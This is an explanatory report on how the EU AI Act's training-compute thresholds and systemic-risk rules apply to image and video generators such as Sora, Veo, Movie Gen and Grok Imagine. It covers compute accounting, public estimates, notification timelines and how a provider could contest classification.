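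The loophole may be smaller than it looks for fast versions of generators, because the student often starts as a copy of the teacher, and another of the Commission's rules requires a provider to count the compute behind any existing parameters it builds into a new model. The guidelines do not specify which rule takes priority. Including the teacher's training seems the better reading, since such a student starts with everything the teacher learned. If one company makes both versions from the same pre-training run, the Commission would in any case treat them as the same model.

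The exclusion matters most when a provider trains a student model from scratch on a teacher model's output. The provider then counts the student's training and the forward passes that generated any private data, but not the teacher's training.

The Commission's rule on reused parameters also applies to model averaging. *Movie Gen* describes fine-tuning several versions of a model on different data and averaging their parameters to make the final one. The compute used to fine-tune every version in the average counts toward the final model's total.

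Reward models are networks that score a generator's output, for example for how attractive a clip looks, so that further training can push the generator towards higher scores. The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models but does not mention the compute used to generate the clips they score. If the generator is then trained on those clips, this compute seems to count under the general rule, and at 100 forward passes per clip it could be large.

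#### The 30% margin

The European Commission allows an overall error of 30% of the reported figure and expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A provider that reports 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP would be within the margin if the true total were 1.05 × 10^25, slightly above the upper threshold. Another provider with the same true total could report 1.4 × 10^25. Both estimates would be acceptable under the annex, but only the higher one would lead to the presumption.

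The margin covers uncertainty about a quantity, and a provider cannot use it to leave out anything the rules require it to count. But it is wide enough that small items such as captions will rarely make an estimate unacceptable.

### Whether a borrowed text encoder counts

Developers often keep a borrowed text encoder "frozen", or unchanged, while they train the rest of the generator. The guidelines do not mention text encoders, so whether the encoder's original training counts is a matter of interpretation.

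The amounts can be considerable. A language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens, takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The shortcut works here because the encoder is an ordinary language model. The result is more than seven times the lower threshold and nearly 8% of the upper one.

The best argument for including the text encoder's training compute is the European Commission's rule on existing parameters, which covers models created by "integrating pre-existing model weights". The general rule also supports including it, because a generator cannot follow a written prompt without its encoder. The *Movie Gen* team combined three encoders with different strengths, and chose one of them partly because its training on huge amounts of text might give it strong reasoning abilities. The encoder's training compute therefore seems to contribute to what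 the generator can do.

A provider could reply that the encoder remains a separate model. The Commission's example of integrating parameters is initialisation, where a developer continues training from existing parameters. A frozen encoder only passes its output to the generator. Movie Gen also uses a language model to rewrite users' short prompts, and it would be hard to justify counting the training of every model that helps prepare the input.

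The annex gives slight support for leaving the text encoder out. The Commission's calculation for the image diffusion model uses only the chip-hours that the developer reported for that model, and adds nothing for a text encoder. But the Commission used that example to set the lower threshold, for which it applies the narrower definition of training compute.

It seems better to count the encoder's training compute toward the 10^25 threshold, at least when the provider supplies the encoder as a built-in part of the generator. The cumulative measure concerns what contributed to the model's capabilities, which depends little on who trained a component or when.

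For the 10^23 FLOP test, it is more plausible to exclude the compute used to train a frozen encoder, because training the generator does not update the encoder. If that compute counted, a small image generator trained with 10^22 FLOP would exceed this lower threshold just because its developer had reused a 7-billion-parameter encoder. Exclusion is still debatable, since the encoder's parameters were trained at some point and could be regarded as part of the finished model.

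It can also be unclear whether an encoder is frozen. *Movie Gen* adapted one of its encoders to longer prompts by training only a small part of it. This extra training counts if it improved the generator, but it probably should not determine how to treat the encoder's earlier training compute.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary, so a cautious provider would calculate the total with and without the encoder's training compute and record which figure it used. With a 7-billion-parameter encoder, the choice would rarely determine whether the generator crosses the upper threshold. It would matter only if the rest of the generator had taken between about 9.2 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a range well inside the error margin.

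With a much larger encoder, the choice to count or exclude the encoder's training compute could determine whether a generator crosses the upper threshold. If a developer used Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, as a frozen encoder, counting that compute would put the generator over the threshold before its own training began, while excluding it could leave the generator far below.

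A model with native image generation does not raise this problem, because training on text and images updates the same model, and all of that compute counts. Two products with similar abilities could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold if one company trained a single model and the other connected two.

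## Which image and video generators exceed 10^25 FLOP

Outsiders can apply the counting rules only when a developer publishes details such as the model's size, the amount of training data or the number of chip-hours. The developers of the leading video generators mostly don't publish these. Epoch AI's list is therefore still the best public guide to which generators exceed the upper threshold, and the only dedicated generators on it are Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. All three entries are educated guesses, based on weaker evidence than the entries for most of the language models on the list.

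### How Epoch AI found its candidates

Epoch searched recent releases from leading developers, the top of benchmark rankings, and the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. It went through the releases of seven companies it knew had enough chips for very large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It looked at other developers more briefly.

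When the developer of a language model had published too little to calculate its training compute directly, Epoch estimated the compute from test scores. It fitted a curve to the scores of models whose compute it knew, then used the curve to estimate how much compute other models had probably used. Video models have no such shared tests. When Google presented Veo 2, for example, it reported how often people preferred the model's clips to those of competitors.

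For video, Epoch instead used a single reference model, Movie Gen, which was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. If another video model came out within a year of Movie Gen and looked worse, Epoch assumed it had used less compute and left it off the list. Epoch included Sora and Veo 2 because they beat Movie Gen in preference tests and on leaderboards, and because their developers had a larger supply of chips.

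Two Chinese video models, Kling and ByteDance's Seedance, also performed well. Epoch thinks they were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, given the chips available to their developers, but lists them among 22 models that it cannot confidently place below that threshold.

Epoch used Stable Diffusion 3, with a reported training compute below 10^23 FLOP, as its reference for still images. An image generator could use fifty times as much compute and still fall short of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch also noted that Recraft V3 ranked near the top of image leaderboards in mid-2025, although its developer probably could not afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch therefore listed no image generators.

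### How far to trust the inference

Epoch checked its method for language models by hiding a model's known compute and estimating it from the scores. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but not always for deciding whether a model exceeds a threshold. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

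Epoch reports no such check for video, and it would be hard to do one with a single reference model. Epoch's compute estimate for that model, Movie Gen, may also be too high, since the calculation from its published architecture gave only about a third as much. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, a competitor could have used twice as much compute as Meta, made visibly better clips, and still stayed well below the threshold.

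Better video clips may not come from more compute. Recraft V3 reached the top of the image rankings even though its developer had modest resources, presumably through better data or methods. Epoch uses this case to explain why it lists no image generators, but the same case also weakens the argument for listing video generators because of their quality.

The hardware evidence shows that OpenAI and Google could have trained a video model with more than 10^25 FLOP, but not that they did. Both companies also needed their chips for language models.

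A separate Epoch AI analysis of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending gives a better idea of how uncertain the Sora entry is. For Sora Turbo, a later version of the first Sora, Epoch used a range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, with a 10% chance that the true figure was lower and a 10% chance that it was higher. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10^25, so unless the uncertainty is lopsided, Epoch's numbers imply roughly even odds that Sora Turbo crossed the threshold. That is less confident than the word "likely" in its list. Epoch chose the range to estimate OpenAI's total spending, not to classify Sora, so the exact midpoint deserves little weight. But a wide range fits the "speculative" label, which Epoch's main database uses for figures that could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

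Factorial Funds' *Under The Hood*, an investor's analysis of the first Sora, reaches a similar answer by another route. It starts from DiT-XL, a research model for images that took about 10^21 FLOP to train, and scales it up:

10^21 × 30 × 4 × 90 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The factor of 30 reflects a larger model, with an assumed 20 billion parameters instead of 675 million. The factor of 4 accounts for more training data, and using 10 instead would raise the result to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The factor of 90 accounts for training on video as well as images. A one-minute clip at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames, which an encoder might compress to 180. Factorial Funds assumes that half of the training examples were clips and half were still images, which brings the average to about 90 frames per example.

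Almost every number here is an assumption. The factor of 90 is especially doubtful because it is based on every training clip being one minute long, the maximum length Sora could generate. If the training clips averaged ten seconds, the factor would be 15 and the estimate would fall to between 1.8 and 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. However, the calculation leaves out the extra compute needed to compare tokens across a long clip, which would raise the total.

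The legal total could also be higher than any of these estimates. Epoch's spending analysis covers only the final training run, while the Commission's cumulative count also includes compute used for work such as generating private training clips. If Sora was close to the threshold, that additional compute could put it over. Sora seems about as likely as not to have exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Epoch gives no comparable range for Veo 2 or Veo 3.

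### Generators with some published figures

Training compute varies very widely, even among the few generators with usable published figures. *Video Generation AI Infrastructure*, a guide from the infrastructure vendor Introl, gives a rough figure for the cluster used to train Open-Sora 2.0, an open video model.

| Generator | Output | What is known or assumed | Training compute (FLOP) | Status of the compute figure |
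|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL | Images | 675 million parameters | About 10^21 | Factorial Funds' reading of the research paper |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Images | Compute only | Below 10^23 | Reported, according to Epoch AI |
| Unnamed model in the Commission's annex | Images | 1 billion parameters; 200,000 A100 hours | 1.1 × 10^23 | Inferred from reported chip-hours |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | Video | About 224 chips | No estimate | The length of the run is missing |
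| Movie Gen | Video | 30 billion parameters; up to 6,144 H100s | 3.2 × 10^24, or just under 10^25 | Inferred from the published architecture; Epoch AI's figure |
| Sora (first version) | Video | 20 billion parameters, assumed | 1.1 to 2.7 × 10^25 | Inferred by Factorial Funds, mostly from assumptions |
| Sora Turbo | Video | Nothing published | 10^24 to 10^26 | Epoch AI's range |

The dedicated image generators in the table cluster around or below the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and the larger video models cluster around the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The figures become less reliable toward the bottom of the table, so the evidence is poorest for the models that matter most for the 10^25 presumption.

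### How quickly a large cluster reaches the threshold

The number of chips a developer has can at least rule some generators out. At the H100 speed that the European Commission uses, but with a more cautious 40% utilisation, N chips need this many seconds to perform 10^25 operations:

10^25 / (N × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4)

The table applies this to clusters of different sizes, treating every chip as an H100.

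| Chips | Comparable cluster | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | Open-Sora 2.0, according to Introl | 3.6 years |
| 2,000 | Upper end of Introl's range for a production-quality video model | 21 weeks |
| 6,000 | Roughly the cluster Meta used for Movie Gen | 7 weeks |
| 40,000 | Epoch AI's low estimate for the language model GPT-4.5 | 1 week |
| 100,000 | Epoch AI's high estimate for GPT-4.5 | 3 days |

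A developer with a few hundred chips will almost certainly stay below the threshold. One with 2,000 chips could cross it, but only by training a single model on all of them for five months. A company with 100,000 chips could do so in less than a week.

The cost is also small for such a company. On these assumptions, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour, the rental price Epoch AI treats as typical. That is about 0.3% of the roughly $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on computing for research and training in 2024.

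The arithmetic makes it entirely plausible that Sora and Veo exceeded 10^25 FLOP. It also shows why chip counts cannot settle the question for the largest developers, which could have trained a model at half or ten times the threshold without outsiders noticing the difference.

### Video generators since mid-2025

In November 2026, Epoch's page still showed the list from mid-2025, which leaves out the later models Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1 and xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0. Epoch aims to add major new models to its main database within about two weeks, but for closed models it relies on what the developer discloses.

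xAI released no information about the technology behind Grok Imagine 1.0 or how it built the model, according to the newsletter article *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*. Similarly, OpenAI's first technical report on Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), explains the general method but leaves out the details of the model and its implementation.

One can still apply Epoch's reasoning to newer models. Grok Imagine 1.0 debuted in first place in the Artificial Analysis Video Arena, where viewers choose between clips without knowing which model made them. It ranked ahead of Veo 3.1, Runway Gen-4.5 and Kling 2.5 Turbo. xAI also had plenty of hardware, since Epoch estimates that xAI trained its language model Grok-3 with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and about 2% of that could bring a video model to the threshold. If quality and hardware are enough to put Veo 3 on the list, they should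 be enough for Grok Imagine too.

But the leading models now score so closely in viewer preference that the scores may be almost useless for estimating compute. On another leaderboard, LM Arena, Veo 3.1 scored 1,371 for text-to-video, Sora 2 Pro 1,369 and Grok Imagine 1,362. Under the Elo system behind these scores, a nine-point gap means viewers prefer the higher-rated model about 51% of the time. Models with scores this close could easily differ several-fold in training compute.

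At least one video generator on sale in 2026 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Several companies can now easily afford a training run of that size, and they have had more than a year to do one since Epoch's review. It is much harder to say with any confidence which generator it is.

### What became of Sora

OpenAI presented the first Sora in February 2024 and later released Sora Turbo. On 30 September 2025, it released Sora 2, which added synchronised dialogue and sound effects, and launched a separate Sora app. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that OpenAI decided in March 2026 to shut Sora down because it consumed too much compute. Sora was no longer available by 26 April.

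The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of wider cuts to "side projects" that needed a lot of servers. The closure covered both the model and the TikTok-like app. As the title indicates, OpenAI has since considered bringing Sora back.

Sora was probably expensive mostly because of the compute used to generate users' clips, which does not count toward either threshold. Factorial Funds estimated that generating clips with the first Sora would use more compute than training it after 15 to 38 million minutes of video. By its figures, people upload about 17 million minutes to TikTok every day, so a popular video app could pass that point quickly. Prices suggest that Sora 2 remained costly to run, although they also depend on commercial strategy. OpenAI charged developers $30 per minute of video for Sora 2 Pro, compared with $12 for Veo 3.1 and $4.20 for Grok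 Imagine.

If OpenAI revives Sora, the company's position under the AI Act will depend on whether it trains the old model further, which would add to that model's training compute total, or trains a new one from scratch.

Like OpenAI, xAI's owner SpaceX has cut back. It has laid off around 60 people, most of the Grok Imagine team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. OpenAI has withdrawn Sora, so the two remaining video models on Epoch's list both belong to Google. Larger clusters make it easier to train video models above the threshold, but companies may decide other projects are a better use of the chips.

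### When a language model makes the pictures itself

Epoch's list contains no image generators, which is slightly misleading because some of the language models on it can also make images. The clearest case is GPT-4o, whose training compute Epoch estimates at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI later gave it native image generation, so it produces images itself instead of passing a prompt to a separate generator.

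In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch groups this feature with other updates to GPT-4o and assumes that an update took between 1% and 100% of the original model's compute. The low end would be about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. An image generator trained from scratch with that amount would be far below the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and its provider would have no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated the model separately.

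The same feature, however, belongs to a model presumed to have high-impact capabilities when it is part of GPT-4o, because a provider's later additions remain part of the same model. The starting point is the "large pre-training run", which the European Commission defines as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. The Commission chose this broad approach because developers merge, compress and retrain models so often that it is hard to say where one ends and another begins.

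The image generator would still fall under the presumption if its image training were treated as a foundational run in its own right, because it started from the language model's parameters and the compute used to train them would still count. A provider could reasonably argue for that treatment if image training used as much compute as the original training, the upper end of Epoch's assumption. The main effect would be that the provider had two models to document instead of one.

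A chatbot developer comes under the presumption of systemic risk because of training that was mostly on text, while a specialist company can make an image generator of similar quality and stay far below the threshold. This difference makes more sense when one considers the whole model than when one compares only the images, because GPT-4o has language abilities as well as image generation, and a user can use both in the same conversation.

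An image model that shares a chatbot's name may not inherit a training-compute total above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's list includes the Pro versions of Gemini 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, but none of Google's smaller, faster Flash versions. For an image model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the total that matters is that of the model Google built it from. If Google distilled that model from a larger one, the larger model's training compute would not count.

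#### Aurora, a new model inside an existing chatbot

xAI's Aurora shows why a shared product name is not enough. The company added Aurora to Grok in December 2024, when the chatbot's language model was Grok-2, which Epoch puts at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Users asked Grok for a picture and received one, much as they later did with GPT-4o.

But The Decoder's *xAI's Aurora image model becomes official, built from scratch* (2024) describes Aurora as an entirely new model. If so, it had its own pre-training run and did not inherit Grok-2's compute. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) explains that Aurora predicts the next token in sequences that mix text and images, so its design is closer to a language model's than to a diffusion transformer's. But inheritance depends on whether xAI started from Grok-2's parameters, not on this similarity in design.

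Aurora could still have crossed the threshold by itself, but the little that xAI published gives no strong reason to think so. The company mentions "billions of examples" from the internet. If there were 5 billion examples of 2,000 tokens each, and the model went through them once, it trained on 10^13 tokens. Aurora is a mixture-of-experts model, so only some of its parameters are active for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, it would need about 170 billion active parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the size of Movie Gen. Longer examples or repeated passes would lower that figure, so this is only a plausibility check.

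#### When a chatbot calls a separate generator

Before Aurora, Grok relied on Flux, an image model from the German company Black Forest Labs. In this kind of setup, the language model turns the user's request into a written prompt for the image generator, which returns a picture. The two models share no parameters, so their training compute is counted separately.

Each provider is responsible for its own model. xAI's language model, Grok-2, was estimated to exceed the threshold, but this did not affect the status of Flux, which would exceed it only if Black Forest Labs had used enough compute to train Flux itself. The same would be true if one company owned both models.

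A developer can therefore change the legal position of its image tool by switching from a separate generator to native image generation, or the reverse, even if users see no difference in the product. Grok Imagine, which xAI now promotes as its newer image and video model, could be a separate generator or an extension of one of the company's language models. xAI has published nothing about how it built the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether its compute count starts from zero or from a language model's total, which is already far above 10^25 FLOP.

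## What happens when a generator crosses 10^25 FLOP, and how a provider can contest it

Suppose a company plans a text-to-video generator that produces only video clips, and expects to use 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. That is twice the upper threshold and about six times the total calculated earlier from Movie Gen's published architecture. The company accepts that its generator is a general-purpose model, but does not think it belongs in the same category as the most capable chatbots.

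The company can argue this to the European Commission, but it must still notify the Commission, and the systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Its chances depend mostly on whether the Commission compares the generator with other video generators or with the best AI models of any kind, and the Act is unclear on this point.

### Notification can come before training

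According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. Because companies plan large pre-training runs well ahead, the Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues proposed a similar moment, when a company commits its resources to pre-training, but wanted more clarity about how certain the company must be. The Commission settled on "reasonably likely". The hypothetical company can be fairly sure its generator will cross the threshold, because even if the true total were 30% below its estimate, the largest error the Commission tolerates, training would still take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

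The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method, including any approximations. A company that expected 9 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to notify yet, but it would have to keep monitoring its compute while it developed the model.

If the Commission discovers that a provider failed to report a model above the threshold, it can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The duties then apply from when the model met the condition, not from the date of the Commission's decision.

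### What the company has to do

The main duties in Article 55 are testing, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and security. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised European standard is available. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, hosts the relevant part of the EU's Code on its *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

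If the company signs this chapter, it must write a safety framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework is due within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release. Assume that the company reserves 20,000 H100 chips on 1 March 2027 and runs them at 40% utilisation, so that training takes 29 days:

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company reserves the chips and estimates 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
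| 15 March | Last day to notify, along with any arguments against the classification |
| 5 April | Training starts |
| 12 April | Last day to complete the safety framework, if the company notified on 15 March |
| About 19 April | Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP and the systemic-risk duties begin |
| 4 May | Training ends |
| Before release | The company completes a full risk assessment and reports on the model to the AI Office |

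The company must complete its framework before anyone can test the finished generator. The framework must define risk levels by measurable capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. Signatories may release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

#### The four risks that every signatory must assess

The Code specifies four systemic risks:

- **CBRN weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more harmful.
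- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must assess all four risks, even though a model that only makes clips seems unlikely to help anyone hack a power station. Some of the assessments can be short, because the Code ties the level of detail to the size of the risk and allows simpler methods where they can conclusively rule a risk out. Harmful manipulation would need more work because the Code covers deception that people cannot reasonably detect, although it emphasises manipulation through extended conversations, which a pure video generator cannot hold.

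The company may save some effort if it already has an older generator that meets the Code's conditions for a "safe reference model". It can treat the new generator as similarly safe for a given risk if it foresees no materially different way of causing harm, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and no other known difference materially increases the risk. It can disregard small improvements that do not affect the risk. If the new generator qualifies, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk. The new generator could qualify for cyberattacks, where both models may have almost no ability. Qualifying for manipulation would be harder if the new generator's main selling point is more convincing footage.

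#### When another harm counts as systemic

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include threats to privacy and democratic processes, and sexual images of people who did not consent. But Appendix 1.2.1 lists three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, taken from the Act:

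1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market.
3. That impact can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses and products that build on the model.

Other characteristics, such as how fast a harm spreads and how hard it is to reverse, help signatories analyse a risk but are not essential. A harm can therefore be severe and appear among the Code's examples without being a systemic risk for a particular generator, so sexual deepfakes may or may not qualify as one.

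#### After release

Signatories must report serious incidents by a deadline that depends on the harm: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental-rights rules. The 15-day category is probably the most relevant to a video generator.

The position may differ if the company builds its generator into a very large online platform. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point to recital 118 of the AI Act. The recital suggests presuming that such a company meets its duties under the Act through the risk management that the Digital Services Act already requires of the platform, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. This could matter for Grok's image tool, which is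 built into X.

### How the company can contest the classification

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that, because of its specific characteristics, its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The provider must submit these arguments with its notification. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and accepts the rebuttal only if well-supported arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

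The main way to contest the classification is to show that the model does not or will not have high-impact capabilities. The Commission reasons that systemic risks are specific to such capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present systemic risks. The provider should include benchmark results, or forecasts if the model does not exist yet. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, training data, inputs and outputs, and expected use of tools.

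The hypothetical company would have to forecast the abilities of a generator it has not started training. It could train smaller versions and extrapolate from their results, but there is no well-established set of video benchmarks for this. Showing what the generator cannot do would be much easier. If the network has no text output and no access to tools, the company can be fairly sure in advance that the generator will not write software.

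#### Safeguards are not a defence

The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards, such as blocking prompts that name real people or watermarking every clip, as grounds for escaping the classification. In its view, the model still poses the risks, and the safeguards belong in the provider's plan for reducing them.

A safeguard can be difficult to distinguish from a missing capability. Suppose the company removes all footage of politicians from its training data, and the generator never learns to depict them. The Code lists filtering training data as a safety measure, which suggests that filtering should not count in a rebuttal. Yet the Commission also asks providers to describe their data curation because it may affect what the model can do. The company can probably rely on the finished generator's demonstrable lack of an ability, but not on having blocked an ability the generator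 has. Someone might still add the missing ability with further training.

#### What happens while the Commission decides

Submitting arguments does not suspend the duties. If the Commission intends to reject them, it must send the provider a draft decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision.

The company would therefore have to prepare its safety framework and risk assessment as if the Commission were going to reject its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the systemic-risk duties end when it informs the company of its decision. The company would have to notify the Commission again if the relevant facts changed substantially, for example if it gave the generator the ability to hold conversations or use software.

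In a statement on the Future of Life Institute page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had drafted it assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and asked the Commission for "a rapid and reliable mechanism" for contesting the presumption. They also suggested that the Commission use its power to raise the threshold.

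### Which models count as the most advanced?

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives the full definition of high-impact capabilities: they "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". It does not specify whether "most advanced" means the most advanced of the same kind or of any kind. The company's rebuttal would probably succeed or fail on this point:

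| | Compared with other video generators | Compared with all general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence | Viewers' preferences and tests of video quality | Tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills |
| Training compute | About six times the architecture-based total for Movie Gen | About 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for the language model Grok-3 |
| Likely position | At or near the top | Far behind the leading language models |
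| Likely outcome | Rebuttal fails | Rebuttal probably succeeds |

If the Commission compares the generator only with other video generators, the company has almost no case. It would have to argue that its model will not be among the best, which would contradict any promise to investors that it will be the best on the market. Only a company whose generator was clearly less capable than its rivals, perhaps because of inefficient training, could expect to win.

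If the comparison includes all general-purpose models, the company can point out that its generator cannot explain a contract, find a bug or plan an experiment. The European Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, and whether that compute suggests the model is among the most advanced. At 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the generator would have used far less compute than the largest language models. The challenge could still fail, because the company would have to address any reasoning or planning abilities that emerged from learning to predict video.

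#### The case for comparing all models

The definition does not divide general-purpose AI models by type of output, which favours comparing a generator with all of them. Recital 111 also calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors of generality", and the Commission considers video models typically narrower than language models.

In research for the Commission, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest a similar approach in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combining scores from a diverse set of benchmarks. Their method, principal components analysis, uses patterns in how models' scores rise and fall together to reduce them to a few measures of general capability. A pure video generator cannot take most tests designed for language models, so it would be unlikely to rank near the top. The study does not represent the Commission's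 position.

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Code's drafters gave three language models as examples: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither group addressed video generators directly.

#### The case for comparing only video generators

Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating models individually, gives the most support for comparing a model only with others of its modality. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, one criterion refers to "thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality" and lists text-to-image as an example. Lawmakers apparently thought that a model could have high-impact capabilities by the standards of its own modality.

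The word "exceptionally" in Article 52(2) also weakens the company's case. If any provider of a pure video generator could avoid the systemic-risk classification by arguing that its model cannot write, the exception would cover a whole class of models. The company could answer that such cases would still be exceptional among models above the threshold, since only 3 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list were video generators.

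It can also be reasonably reconciled with Annex XIII. The annex guides the Commission when it designates individual models. Lawmakers may have wanted the Commission to consider each modality in those decisions, while reserving the automatic presumption for models that are advanced overall. On this view, the Commission could still designate a dangerous video generator after accepting a rebuttal.

The definition also does not specify how many capabilities must match those of the leading models. If one were enough, an excellent video generator could qualify even in a comparison with chatbots, because it makes better clips than they do. But so could any general-purpose model that was the best at a single ordinary task. The Commission instead asks whether a model is "amongst the most advanced models", which seems to call for a judgement of the model as a whole.

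Comparing all general-purpose models seems to fit the definition somewhat better. But the reference to each modality in Annex XIII is hard to dismiss, and the Commission has not explained which comparison it would use. The company has a serious argument, but it should not plan its release on the assumption that it will win.

The same uncertainty affects the Code's security rules. Signatories do not have to apply them to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, but the Code does not specify which capabilities to compare. A leading video generator is worse than many downloadable language models at reasoning and writing, but may be better than every downloadable model at making video.

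### Does the model also have to present a systemic risk?

The company could also argue that its generator presents no systemic risk even if it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by the three characteristics that the Code calls essential. Under that definition, the market impact can result from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

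Hacker and colleagues conclude from this definition that the systemic-risk duties apply only if a model has high-impact capabilities and also meets the other parts of the definition. Otherwise, they argue, all of the most advanced models would count as systemically risky, even any that could not cause such harm.

The most plausible way to reconcile the Act's provisions is to presume that a model above the threshold presents systemic risk, and let the provider prove otherwise. Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and mentions no further test. Recital 112, quoted on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 52*, extends the presumption from high-impact capabilities to systemic risk itself. But Article 52(2) would make little sense if a provider could never show that a model with those capabilities does not present systemic risk.

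The Commission accepts that a provider can make this argument, but its rule on safeguards limits what the provider can say. Hacker and colleagues say an advanced model might not present systemic risk if, for example, it has near-perfect guardrails, but the Commission would reject that reason.

#### What "specific" could mean

A more promising argument for the company concerns the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three interpretations:

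- **Only the most advanced models pose this type of risk.** Very little would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- **The most advanced models pose a significantly higher level of this risk.** A familiar harm can qualify if these models make it much more likely or more severe.
- **The risk comes from an ability that the most advanced models have, even if other models share it.** Image generation could itself be a high-impact capability, and many more harms would qualify.

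They would prefer a broader definition, but conclude that the current law requires a significantly higher level of risk. The hypothetical company could therefore admit that its generator is among the most advanced, but argue that smaller models already make the same harms about as easy to cause. For example, Hacker and colleagues note that image models far from the frontier already produce sexual images. This argument does not rely on safeguards, so the Commission could not reject it for doing so.

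However, the company would need to make this argument for every relevant risk. That could be difficult for manipulation, because more realistic footage might deceive people whom a weaker generator would not. Hacker and colleagues consider the whole requirement a mistake, since a harm can be widespread and severe without being specific to the newest models.

They also criticise the moving standard. As better models appear, an older one can drop out of the "most advanced" group even though its use and the harm it causes have not changed. Article 52 does not clearly provide for this. It lets providers request a reassessment after an individual designation, but has no equivalent procedure for a model that came under the compute presumption and later dropped out of that group.

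The value-chain requirement may fit video less naturally than it first appears. Hacker and colleagues distinguish a model's spread into other companies' products from the spread of content among users. A viral fake clip is the second kind of spread. The case for systemic risk would be stronger if many businesses built the generator into their own apps, each of which could produce similar clips.

### Designation below the threshold

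The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. Under Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts.

Annex XIII sets out what the Commission must consider:

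| Criterion | How it might apply to an image or video generator |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Larger generators are more likely candidates |
| Quality or size of the training data | The number of latent tokens depends partly on the compressor |
| Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | Large runs count even below 10^25 FLOP |
| Inputs and outputs | The Commission can consider the state of the art for each modality |
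| Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | A generator that only makes clips would usually score low |
| Business users | At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU create a presumption of high market impact |
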